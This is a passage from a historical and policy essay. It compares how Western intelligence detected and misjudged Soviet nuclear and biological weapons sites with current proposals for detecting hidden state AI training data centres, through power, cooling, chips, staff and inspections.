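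The methods that had worked on nuclear plants were of little help with biological weapons plants, which have no signature like a diffusion plant's power lines or a reactor's heat. Biological weapons plants grow microbes in fermenters, closed vessels that drug and vaccine makers also use. Both kinds of factory need electricity, clean water, air filters and refrigeration, and buy much the same supplies.

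Air sampling would not have helped much either, because a biological plant with working filters should release almost nothing. The Sverdlovsk outbreak gave the West evidence only because the filtering failed. Stockpiles are also hard to estimate, because a country can store a small amount of bacteria and grow more when it wants a weapon. Twenty doublings turn one gram into about a tonne.

Even a sample from inside a laboratory might not prove a violation, because a country may legally keep anthrax for making vaccines. The Russian general Valentin Yevstigneyev made this argument in 1998, while still denying that Compound 19 had caused the epidemic. He said the compound had held only a few ampoules of anthrax in 1979, for testing vaccines. He admitted that a workshop there had once copied small American biological bombs, but said the military needed the copies to study how to detect an attack.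 An outsider could not refute this by looking at the equipment, because the difference between defence and attack was in the quantities, the plans and the orders.

After the accident, the Soviet Union established a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to replace the anthrax production it had lost at Sverdlovsk. The plant had an estimated capacity of 300 tons of spores in 220 days. An overhead photograph could show the size of the buildings, the fences and any storage bunkers, which might well make an analyst suspicious, but it could not show what was in the fermenters.

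Biological weapons plants may often have been empty. Hoffman describes Stepnogorsk as a place where the Soviet Union was prepared to make tons of anthrax if the order came from Moscow. A biological plant could begin production when war was near, but nuclear plants had to run for years to build up a stock of plutonium or enriched uranium, which gave analysts time to measure their heat and power.

### Pasechnik, the visits and Alibek

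In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, defected to Britain. He told the British that the civilian institutes were parts of one weapons programme and were developing genetically engineered microbes, which no photograph could have shown. The British quietly passed this on to the Americans, whose case had until then rested largely on Sverdlovsk and on circumstantial evidence.

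Soviet officials guessed what Pasechnik would reveal and disagreed about how to respond. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the West and telling it that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict every Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry gave way the next day.

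On 14 May the British and American ambassadors in Moscow formally protested about a large secret programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent President Gorbachev a letter about it. Hoffman finds Zaikov's account so selective that he concludes Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to the world. Even a spy reading Gorbachev's correspondence might therefore have been misled about the programme.

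US Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter privately with Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze on a drive to a monastery town outside Moscow. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. His talking points for their meeting that August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

After long negotiations, British and American experts made their first visits to the biological facilities in January 1991. The Russians continued to deny everything, and the visitors left more suspicious than before. Unlike earlier analysts, they could compare what their hosts told them with Pasechnik's information. An admission came only in the spring of 1992, when Yeltsin said in an interview, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush", and complained that his own experts had tried to keep the truth from him.

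Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, defected after the Soviet Union collapsed. As Biopreparat's deputy director, he knew far more about the whole organisation than the head of a single institute could. He reported that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and he had developed the more virulent strain made at Stepnogorsk. Wampler and Blanton conclude from his account that the Reagan administration had understated the programme in its accusations, which many scientists had thought exaggerated.

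Alibek's position makes him a strong witness on Biopreparat and Stepnogorsk, but a weaker one on the accident at Sverdlovsk, which he heard about from others. The Americans did not learn the full extent of the Stepnogorsk plant until 1995, when newly independent Kazakhstan let a team of scientists and officials inside.

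## Checking the assessments against Russian records after 1991

Russia has published many documents on its plutonium programme over the past three decades, according to NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024). Veterans of the nuclear plants have also written memoirs. Historians can now compare what Western analysts believed with what the plants were doing. This is easier for dates than for quantities. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever declared how much weapons material it had made. The old estimates of quantity can therefore be checked only against newer estimates.

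### How long it took to find the sites

The table covers seven sites. "By" marks the latest possible date, since analysts may have known earlier.

| Site | Founded | Work started | First credible Western report | First useful photograph | Function correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arzamas-16 | 1946 | 1947 | Unknown | Unknown | By 1965 |
| Sverdlovsk-44 | 1946 | 1949 | By 1954 | 1959 | 1955 |
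| Chelyabinsk-40 | 1947 | 1948 | By 1951 | Unknown (still under cloud in 1961) | By 1951 |
| Sverdlovsk-45 | 1947 | About 1949 | By 1954 | 1959 | Between 1959 and 1965 |
| Tomsk-7 | 1949 | 1953 | By 1957 | 1957 | 1957 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | 1950 | 1958 | 1951 | 1957 | Between about 1961 and 1965 |
| Krasnoyarsk-45 | 1956 | 1962 | Unknown | Unknown | By 1965 |

Western intelligence typically got a credible report of a site's location within seven years of its founding. The report on Krasnoyarsk-26 came after only one year, but the defector who gave it thought the Russians were opening a uranium mine.

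Western intelligence typically took about nine years from a site's founding to learn what it did. Because the plants took years to build, this was usually only three to six years after production began, but the delay still mattered. Lowenhaupt writes that Sverdlovsk-44 produced the enriched uranium for the third Soviet test in 1951, four years before the returning Germans identified the plant.

Analysts could date a nuclear test within weeks, but they were much slower to date the steps leading up to it. In July 1948 the CIA reported to President Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that it was still impossible to determine the project's exact status. The first production reactor had started only weeks before. CIA's *NIE 11-3A-54* shows that by February 1954, less than six years after the reactor started, the agencies had dated its startup to the correct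 year.

Analysts took longest to estimate output. They did not have a good figure for the electricity going into Sverdlovsk-44 until 1959, ten years after the plant opened. In 1965 they were still very unsure how much enriched uranium the plant produced with that electricity.

### Enriched uranium

*The Soviet Nuclear Program* summarises an American estimate, made in about 1961, that the Soviet Union had produced 76 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium by the middle of that year. The best check on this estimate is in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, where Podvig (2011) reconstructed the capacity of each enrichment plant from Russian sources. He gives no total for 1961, but a rough one can be calculated from the plant capacities.

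Sverdlovsk-44 had a capacity of 0.9 million separative work units (SWU) a year at the end of 1957 and about 1.8 million in 1962. Tomsk-7 started in July 1953 and reached 1.3 million SWU a year in 1961. The plant at Angarsk started in October 1957 and reached the same capacity in 1963. If capacity grew steadily between these dates, the three plants had produced about 13 million SWU by mid-1961. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 193 to 211 SWU, depending on the uranium fed in and how much uranium-235 stays in the waste, so the plants' output would have been enough for 62 to 67 tonnes.

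By this reckoning, the American figure was only 10 to 25 per cent too high. The difference may not be real, because growth was probably uneven and the reconstruction could easily be wrong by a fifth. The analysts also listed the right plants. The third plant they suspected, near Lake Baikal, was Angarsk, and Krasnoyarsk-45 did not start until October 1962.

The forecast in the same estimate was much worse. It put the total at 285 tonnes by mid-1966, which meant making another 209 tonnes in five years. That would have taken at least 40 million SWU, or 8 million a year, but Podvig's figures suggest that all four plants together could do only about 7 million a year even at the end of the period. Steady growth would have brought the total to about 180 to 195 tonnes, so the forecast was roughly 50 per cent too high. The analysts had apparently expected the Russians to expand their plants much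 faster than they did.

Podvig's history also gives a rough idea of the Soviet machines' efficiency, which American analysts could not work out from power lines. In the spring of 1959 Sverdlovsk-44 was drawing about 910 megawatts, or 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and had a capacity of roughly 1.15 million SWU a year. Each SWU therefore took about 6,900 kilowatt-hours, twice the American figure. An analyst who assumed American efficiency would have estimated that the plant could produce 12 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium a year instead of 6. The 1961 total was much closer to the true figure than that, so the analysts must have allowed for less efficient machines or made other mistakes that cancelled this one out.

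Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union produced 1,250 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, plus or minus 120, over its whole history. He starts with about 400 million SWU of enrichment work, plus or minus 5 per cent, and subtracts 136 million for power stations, ships and research reactors. This leaves 264 million for weapons-grade uranium. The margin of error on that remainder is about 8 per cent, because the subtraction reduces the total without reducing the error. Uncertainty about the waste raises the margin to nearly 10 per cent.

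Two years earlier, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) had put Russia's remaining stock at about 950 tonnes in 2008, with a margin of at least 30 per cent. Podvig's figure for September 2010 was 760 tonnes. Russia was diluting some of its weapons uranium for sale as reactor fuel, but not nearly fast enough to explain the difference. Much of it came from a change in the estimates themselves, twenty years after the end of the Cold War.

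### Plutonium

In 1947, American analysts used calcium shipments to estimate that the Soviet Union was building reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. Russian records support this estimate. Bukharin and colleagues list a 100-megawatt reactor at Chelyabinsk-40 in 1948, followed by 300-megawatt reactors in July 1950 and April 1951. The total passed 500 megawatts less than four years after the estimate.

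Pollution records give a separate check on early plutonium output. By the end of 1951 the plant had discharged about 300,000 curies each of strontium-90 and caesium-137 into the Techa river. Making a gram of plutonium produces 3.3 curies of strontium-90 and 3.6 curies of caesium-137, so the discharges imply that the plant had made 83 to 91 kilograms of plutonium by then. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* rounds this to 100, which agrees with an estimate from the reactors' operating data. In 1949 American analysts had expected two large reactors to make 100 to 200 kilograms a year, so they had the size of the programme about right but would have overestimated its early output.

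The 1961 estimate gave no single plutonium figure to check, so the best comparison is with work by outside analysts 30 years later. In their 1991 article *A First Look at the Soviet Bomb Complex*, Cochran and Norris used what they knew of the reactors to estimate the Soviet stock at 115 to 140 tonnes. The krypton-85 method, after they allowed for other uses, gave 115 tonnes. Evgeni Mikerin, who was in charge of producing nuclear materials, had told American visitors in 1989 that the Soviet Union had made "a little bit more than you", which implied just over 100 tonnes.

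Podvig's later figure is 145 tonnes, but it appears to include what the last reactors made before they closed between 2008 and 2010. NTI reports that Russia has extracted 15 tonnes from those reactors' fuel since 1997. Russia probably produced another 5 to 10 tonnes in the early 1990s. Subtracting both amounts leaves about 120 to 125 tonnes for the Soviet period.

| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Later reconstruction |
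|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium by mid-1961 | 76 tonnes | 62 to 67 tonnes, give or take a fifth |
| Weapons-grade uranium by mid-1966 | 285 tonnes, forecast in about 1961 | About 180 to 195 tonnes, with at least as large a margin |
| Plutonium by about 1990 | 115 to 140 tonnes, from outside analysts in 1991 | About 120 to 125 tonnes, with a margin of up to 30 per cent |

Krypton sampling therefore seems to have given a good estimate of the total, although the later figure is too uncertain to show how accurate it was. The krypton and reactor data gave similar estimates, which is reassuring because the two methods rely on different evidence.

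### Mistakes that lasted

Cochran and Norris were much less successful with Krasnoyarsk-26. They believed its three underground reactors used heavy water and made tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. Satellite images from 1989 showed two streams of warm water entering the Yenisei, but the heat could not show what was inside the reactors. The American physicist Frank von Hippel visited the city in June 1996. In *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors*, he and Bunn describe the reactor core as a huge graphite block with 2,700 fuel channels, patterned on the American reactors at Hanford.

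The mistake affected expectations of which reactors the Soviet Union would close. Moscow had promised in 1989 to shut down all its plutonium reactors by 2000, and Cochran and Norris thought the promise might not cover reactors that made tritium. In fact, all three reactors made plutonium. Two closed in 1992, and the third ran until 2010 because the city needed its heat.

In 1965 American intelligence correctly listed Krasnoyarsk-26 as a plutonium site. Two leading independent experts knew less about its purpose in 1991 than the CIA had known 26 years earlier. They also had to guess where the main warhead assembly plants were, although the CIA had found several of them by 1965.

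The CIA made a long-lasting mistake of its own about Sverdlovsk-45. In 1954 its analysts knew of two atomic sites in the northern Urals and wondered whether the Russians were enriching uranium in more than one way, but they seem to have dropped the idea once the Germans had identified Sverdlovsk-44 as the diffusion plant. Sverdlovsk-45 did use a second method, separating the two kinds of uranium with magnets in an electromagnetic plant. According to Bukharin and colleagues, the plant took partly enriched uranium from Sverdlovsk-44 and raised the share of uranium-235 from 70 to 90 per cent.

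By the time a U-2 photographed Sverdlovsk-45 in 1959, the Russians had converted part of it to warhead assembly. The analysts correctly identified its function at the time but did not learn about its earlier one. In 1967 Lowenhaupt still wrote that the Russians had never used electromagnetic separation to produce enriched uranium.

Russian sources disagree about how badly American analysts misjudged the gas centrifuge. Bukharin writes that the large centrifuge plant at Sverdlovsk-44 was complete by 1964, when American analysts judged significant production by this method unlikely. Podvig writes that the plant opened in three stages between 1964 and 1966. If Podvig is right, the analysts were wrong about future centrifuge production but nearly right about production up to 1964. The pilot plant of 1957 had about 2,400 centrifuges and could do only 1,500 SWU a year, enough for about 8 kilograms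 of weapons-grade uranium, so missing it did not affect the totals.

*Soviet Nuclear Program* still treated centrifuge experiments as speculative in 1969, which is harder to excuse. By 1971 centrifuges provided nearly four-fifths of the capacity at Sverdlovsk-44. They did about 70 per cent of all Soviet enrichment up to 1988, so an analyst who kept assuming the Soviets used diffusion would eventually have misjudged most of the country's production.

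### People, machines and Soviet publications

Bukharin and Lowenhaupt disagree about which sources mattered most. Bukharin concludes that remote technical systems were the best American sources, and that gaps remained because the West lacked reliable people on the ground. Lowenhaupt argues that analysts could not have understood the U-2 pictures of the enrichment and uranium metal plants without the Germans.

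The dates in the table of sites fit Lowenhaupt's view better for the years before 1957. Analysts knew what Chelyabinsk-40 and Sverdlovsk-44 did before they had a useful photograph of either. Evidence from returnees and a fur hat guided the U-2 flight over Tomsk-7. Bukharin's view fits the later cases. Photographs revealed the warhead plant at Sverdlovsk-45, which the Germans had been unable to explain, and the reactors at Tomsk-7, which could not be inferred from the hat. Satellite images were probably the most important evidence of what Krasnoyarsk-26 and Krasnoyarsk-45 were for.

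Lowenhaupt's claim applies only to uranium plants. In *Somewhere in Siberia*, he calls what the CIA learned about the Siberian power station "the key" to understanding Soviet plutonium production. Most of that information came from a film the Russians showed in Geneva, not from a secret human source or a remote sensor. Charles Reeves likewise relied mainly on Soviet newspapers and technical journals to trace the Urals power lines. Both men's arguments give too little credit to what the Soviet government itself published.

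Bukharin's own earlier work gives Lowenhaupt some support. When Bukharin and colleagues studied old Corona photographs in 1999, they could easily identify the reactors and enrichment plants, and published memoirs and visitors' accounts helped them interpret those pictures. Warhead plants were harder to interpret, partly because so little about their history had become public. The photographs of both kinds of plant were equally old and came from the same satellites, so the accounts probably did make a difference, although warhead plants also look less distinctive.

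Bukharin is right that better human sources could have revealed the centrifuges. The Germans had described the early experiments but left before the Russians built the plants. An engineer still working at Sverdlovsk-44 could have corrected the American view. It is much less certain that such a person could have supplied production figures. Bukharin quotes Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop at Chelyabinsk-40, as recalling that he and his colleagues did not know how much plutonium was in the boxes they sent out. Even when Gladyshev was the plant's chief engineer, only the director knew the production plan, and staff made a single copy of each document. Air samples were probably a better source on plutonium output than almost any spy the West could have recruited.

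### What the files leave out

All these comparisons rely on records that governments chose to release, which probably make the analysts look better than they were. Many of the most detailed accounts are articles that Lowenhaupt wrote for the CIA's classified journal, which the agency began releasing in the 1990s. He was frank about mistakes, including his own. But he wrote about puzzles that he and his colleagues had worked on, so even the failures he described mostly concern places that the CIA eventually found.

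The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, found that US Army intelligence had released information about the sources of its reports on the Soviet nuclear programme, while the CIA had released none. Refugees and former prisoners who talked to the Army are therefore easier to trace than the CIA's informants. This makes it risky to conclude that the CIA had few good human sources, which Bukharin's argument requires.

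Some important estimates stayed secret for decades. CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1961), very probably the source of the 76-tonne figure, came out only in October 1999. Many judgements would be impossible to mark right or wrong even with the full text. *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, a CIA essay on the problem, notes that analysts often predict what will follow if some event occurs, but the event never happens. It also asks how far off a number must be to count as an error. Most people would call a prediction of 500 missiles a success if there turned out to be 510, but there is no obvious point at which a larger gap would make it a failure.

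Analysts would have had no file on a plant they never suspected, but Russian lists can help identify such plants. Bukharin and colleagues name 21 main facilities that designed weapons or made their materials and parts. Bukharin's account of the 1965 estimate includes all six that produced plutonium or enriched uranium, but only four of the other fifteen. The eleven it omits include Avangard, the first Soviet factory to produce warheads in series, which had operated inside Arzamas-16 since 1951.

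The CIA may have missed fewer than eleven facilities. The list dates from 1999, so some of the eleven may not have existed in 1965, and the CIA may have known about others without mentioning them in the estimate. But the 21 facilities are only a small part of the complex, which by the late 1980s had about 150 institutes and plants and more than a million employees.

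## Whether a hidden state AI programme could be detected, 2023 to 2026

Like Western intelligence in 1945, AI policy researchers now have to ask whether a rival state could build something dangerous in secret. Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, usually run on many thousands of specialised chips in one data centre. In 2025 several groups proposed international agreements to limit this training. Such an agreement would achieve little if a country could break it in a hidden data centre.

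Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish finding hidden data centres from checking what known ones are doing. They describe six main ways to verify an agreement. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. A device attached to a chip can't lead inspectors to a data centre they don't know about, so human sources probably matter more for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement.

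Researchers have no archive of exposed secret AI programmes to learn from. Most of their evidence comes from calculations and from data centres whose owners were not trying to hide them.

### Power and cooling

An AI data centre uses a lot of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, as a gaseous diffusion plant did, so it needs a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research group, uses that equipment to estimate how much power a site can use. Its analysts count the chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images, work out from industry figures how much heat they can remove, and convert that into the site's total power. They divide the total by about 1.3 to get the power that reaches the computers, because cooling and other equipment uses the rest.

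Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) combines this method with building permits and company statements to track 13 large American sites. Together they had the computing power of about 2.5 million H100s, or roughly 15 per cent of all the AI computing power delivered to customers worldwide in recent years. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement.)

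The power estimates are rough. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Epoch's method gave 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, against a published figure of 300. Analysts can count the fans on a cooling tower but cannot see how fast they turn, and some Amazon data centres may have no clearly visible cooling equipment. When Charles Reeves used transmission lines to estimate the power going into Sverdlovsk-44 in 1959, his margin of error was only 15 per cent.

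Electrical equipment was a better guide at Colossus too. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations. The Federation's analyst inferred from the size of a third that it could supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's figure. The utility serving a secret site would not publish these figures.

Satellites can also photograph heat. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. A thermal image can suggest how much power a building uses, but it doesn't show what the power is for. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of what was probably a 700-megawatt Bitcoin mine in Texas, sharp enough to show details 3.5 metres across. A Bitcoin mine, like an AI data centre, is a building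 full of hot computers, but its chips can't train AI models.

A site's power use might show whether it is training AI. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a fast probe clamped to a chip's power cables can tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, though some evasive tactics defeat it. Inspectors would more often have to use a meter for the whole site, which takes readings about a million times less often, and the equipment between the chips and the meter blurs the pattern. The paper concludes that operators can hide training, and that the important question is whether they can do it cheaply. A foreign intelligence agency would also have to get a meter onto the supply.

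Wasil and colleagues suggest that spies could steal records from the electricity grid instead. A government could avoid such records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Following power lines, as Reeves did, would not expose a site with its own reactor, although someone would still have to build the reactor and remove its heat.

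### Construction, chips and staff

A large data centre is probably easiest to notice during construction. The sites Epoch AI tracks take 1 to 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt, and each gigawatt costs about $30 billion. Epoch's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that about 3,000 people were working at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. Epoch argues that the number of people and firms involved would make such a project much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was.

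Satellite images can track the construction of a data centre well once analysts know where to look. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation's analyst found that the foundations were unfinished on 3 April and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of computers the building will hold.

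The Federation is much less confident that satellites can find a data centre nobody has reported, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Epoch AI usually starts with a lead from a source other than satellite images. Its *Methodology* describes how analysts read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. This is cueing, as when a tailor's memories guided the U-2 to Tomsk-7. Intelligence agencies have more and better images than Epoch does, so they may need fewer leads.

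Analysts can also try to account for the chips, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Using Epoch's data, they trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

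As with krypton-85, analysts subtract what they can explain from an estimated total, so a small error in the total can be as large as the remainder. An error of 5 per cent in the production figure would be about a million chips, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think are missing. The total is still useful as a rough limit on what anyone could be hiding.

Smuggling makes the figures less reliable. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators from both parties also asked him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written evidence, Huang said he had not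 believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He added that Nvidia had introduced a system, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines the questions the hearing left open, including how many chips had reached China. The number matters more than the fact of smuggling, because a hidden programme could not compete with the leading companies using a few thousand chips but might with several hundred thousand. Even a perfect record of where chips are would not show who uses them, because customers can rent them from another country.

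China also makes its own AI chips, which Nvidia's tracking can't cover. But the best Chinese supplier, Huawei, depends on scarce memory. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Huawei would produce only about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia, even if it smuggled in ten times the usable high-bandwidth memory it could get at home. Large secret purchases of memory could therefore be a useful clue, as the nickel mesh from East Germany was in the 1950s. Another possible clue, from a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, is an unexplained slowdown in deliveries of Chinese generators and transformers, which might mean China is keeping them for its own data centres. This would be weak evidence alone, since a worldwide building boom also causes delays.

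Analysts outside government have estimated China's total computing power from such data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database of chip imports based on customs and production figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives its own estimate and expresses the hope that the American government secretly has a credible one. Better secret figures may well exist, but nobody outside government can tell.

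Specialist staff are the least studied of these signatures. The CIA identified Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow partly by finding which physicists shared its telephone numbers. A modern agency could watch for researchers who stop publishing or disappear from their usual employers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that only two included monitoring where researchers work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including some specifically for finding covert projects.

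A disappearance would not prove much, because researchers change jobs and companies keep secrets for commercial reasons. A government could also have people do secret work without leaving their current company. Whistleblowers could reveal such work, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they would be, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

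### One gigawatt in 1959 and now

A one-gigawatt data centre draws about as much power as Reeves estimated for Sverdlovsk-44 in 1959. About 770 megawatts of that reaches the computers. Epoch reports that a standard rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and uses a little over 100 kilowatts. The site could therefore run about 7,700 racks, or at most about 550,000 chips.

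A site's power alone does not determine how much computing it can do, because some chips are much more efficient than others. The table applies the efficiency of two real data centres to a one-gigawatt site, using figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on a site in Inner Mongolia, and *Meta Eagle Mountain*, on one in Utah. The middle row uses Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

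| Type of computers | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Total for a one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips at Horinger | 480 | 370,000 |
| Nvidia H100s | 770 | 590,000 |
| Meta's computers at Eagle Mountain | 1,140 | 870,000 |

The best of these computers do about 2.4 times as much work per megawatt as the worst, which makes it hard to estimate a site's output from its power use. CIA analysts had a similar difficulty at Sverdlovsk-44, where they missed the change to centrifuges. Analysts today know more about the machines, because companies publish what their chips can do and customs records give some idea of who has which type. A state that had secretly developed a much better chip could still mislead them, but the state would need somewhere to make the chip.

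Reeves measured one plant's electricity with a margin of error of 150 megawatts either way, enough to run nearly 90,000 H100s. An analyst who measured a region's electricity as accurately could still overlook a large AI data centre.

### The smallest site analysts could find

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. Sverdlovsk-44 used a hundred times that much power. They equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip, but 10 megawatts would run about 6,000 once the rest of the server and the cooling are included.

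Their reasoning starts with the cooling equipment, which gets harder to recognise as sites get smaller:

- A 10-megawatt data centre may occupy only about 2,000 square metres but have a row of tall cooling towers beside it. Only about 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.
- A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
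- A 100-kilowatt site can fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

This makes a threshold of around 10 megawatts plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. It comes from one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Those four had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test included none between 3.2 and 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies might do better.

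Finding a data centre in a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. If 3 per cent of a million small buildings have cooling towers, analysts would have 30,000 buildings to check. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch as saying that its survey may leave out many sites below 100 megawatts. That figure is ten times the supposed threshold, and the survey covers the United States, where permits are public.

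Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government trying to hide a site could have a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. They say the effects of deliberate concealment are very uncertain. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 170 megawatts, more than three times what the first diffusion plant at Sverdlovsk-44 used.

Computers would still need cooling underground, as the reactors at Krasnoyarsk-26 did. Excavation can also be visible, although Scher and Thiergart warn that some methods of detecting it can't distinguish a data centre from any other underground construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed as another possible hiding place. It says it is unclear whether leading models could feasibly be trained there, and that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable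 such sites would be.

Whether a 10-megawatt threshold is good enough depends on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach the proposed limits in the following times.

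| Proposed limit on one training run | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (one proposal) | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ operations (one proposal) | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ operations (two proposals) | 8 years |

Satellites could therefore greatly help to enforce the loosest limit but would be almost useless for enforcing the strictest. The strictest proposal would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which could fit in a cupboard.

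The leading companies use far more computing power than the hidden site's 10,000 H100s. In late 2025, Epoch projected that the largest training run two years later could need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 250 times as many. But 10,000 H100s have more raw computing power than the 25,000 older chips on which OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, one of the most advanced models of 2023. A state could probably hide enough computers to train a model like GPT-4, but not enough to match the leading companies' newest models in a reasonable time.

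### Civilian cover

AI data centres look more like the biological weapons plants of Biopreparat, which could hide behind ordinary civilian work, than like Chelyabinsk-40, which had no civilian plutonium plants to blend in with. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it leaves out many Chinese and company-owned sites. Bitcoin mines, smelters and chip factories also use a lot of power day and night.

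A government could run a hidden AI programme in part of a publicly known commercial data centre, without needing a secret building. Epoch says even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it, because AI companies rent computers under agreements that are sometimes secret.

The best reply is that there are few enough large data centres for inspectors to visit them all. Under an agreement, they could install devices to check what the chips were doing and whether the operators had accounted for all the computing. Baker and colleagues think such methods could eventually work, though many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. All this depends on governments letting inspectors in. Without an agreement, the cover would probably be very effective, since a foreign agency would have little reason to suspect a known commercial site.

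### Dispersed computing

Developers can also split a training run among many small sites that exchange results over the internet. Each site may then be too small for satellites to find. Epoch expected companies to keep training mostly in single data centres until late 2027, partly because links between sites add points of failure. A government trying to hide its work would have a much stronger reason to accept the inconvenience than a company would.

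But more sites give inspectors more chances. If inspectors have a probability p of finding each site, their chance of finding at least one of N sites is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates how many inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one secret site within two years. The table gives its figures for very small sites. Judging by the paper's other cases, each would have roughly 16 chips. The third column comes from the formula above.

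| Size of training run | Secret sites needed | Chance of finding each site that inspectors need | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 21% | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2.3% | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 0.23% | 267 |

Large dispersed runs are therefore easier to catch than small ones. Bigger sites may not help the evader either. One site with 2,048 chips would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but inspectors would need only 329 inspections a year, presumably because few places use that much power.

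According to the paper, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even the largest figure in the table is possible for a government searching its own country. It is much less realistic in a foreign country, because a state secretly breaking an agreement would hardly let foreign inspectors choose 24,000 buildings a year to enter, or give them honest data from its electricity grid. The calculation is useful against a state programme mainly if the agreement includes strong rights of inspection.

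The paper estimates that one or two technicians could keep 130 small, dispersed sites running, which would leave few potential whistleblowers. Electricians, internet providers and building workers might still notice something odd, but they would probably not know what it was for, just as Soviet construction workers often did not.

### Better chips and algorithms

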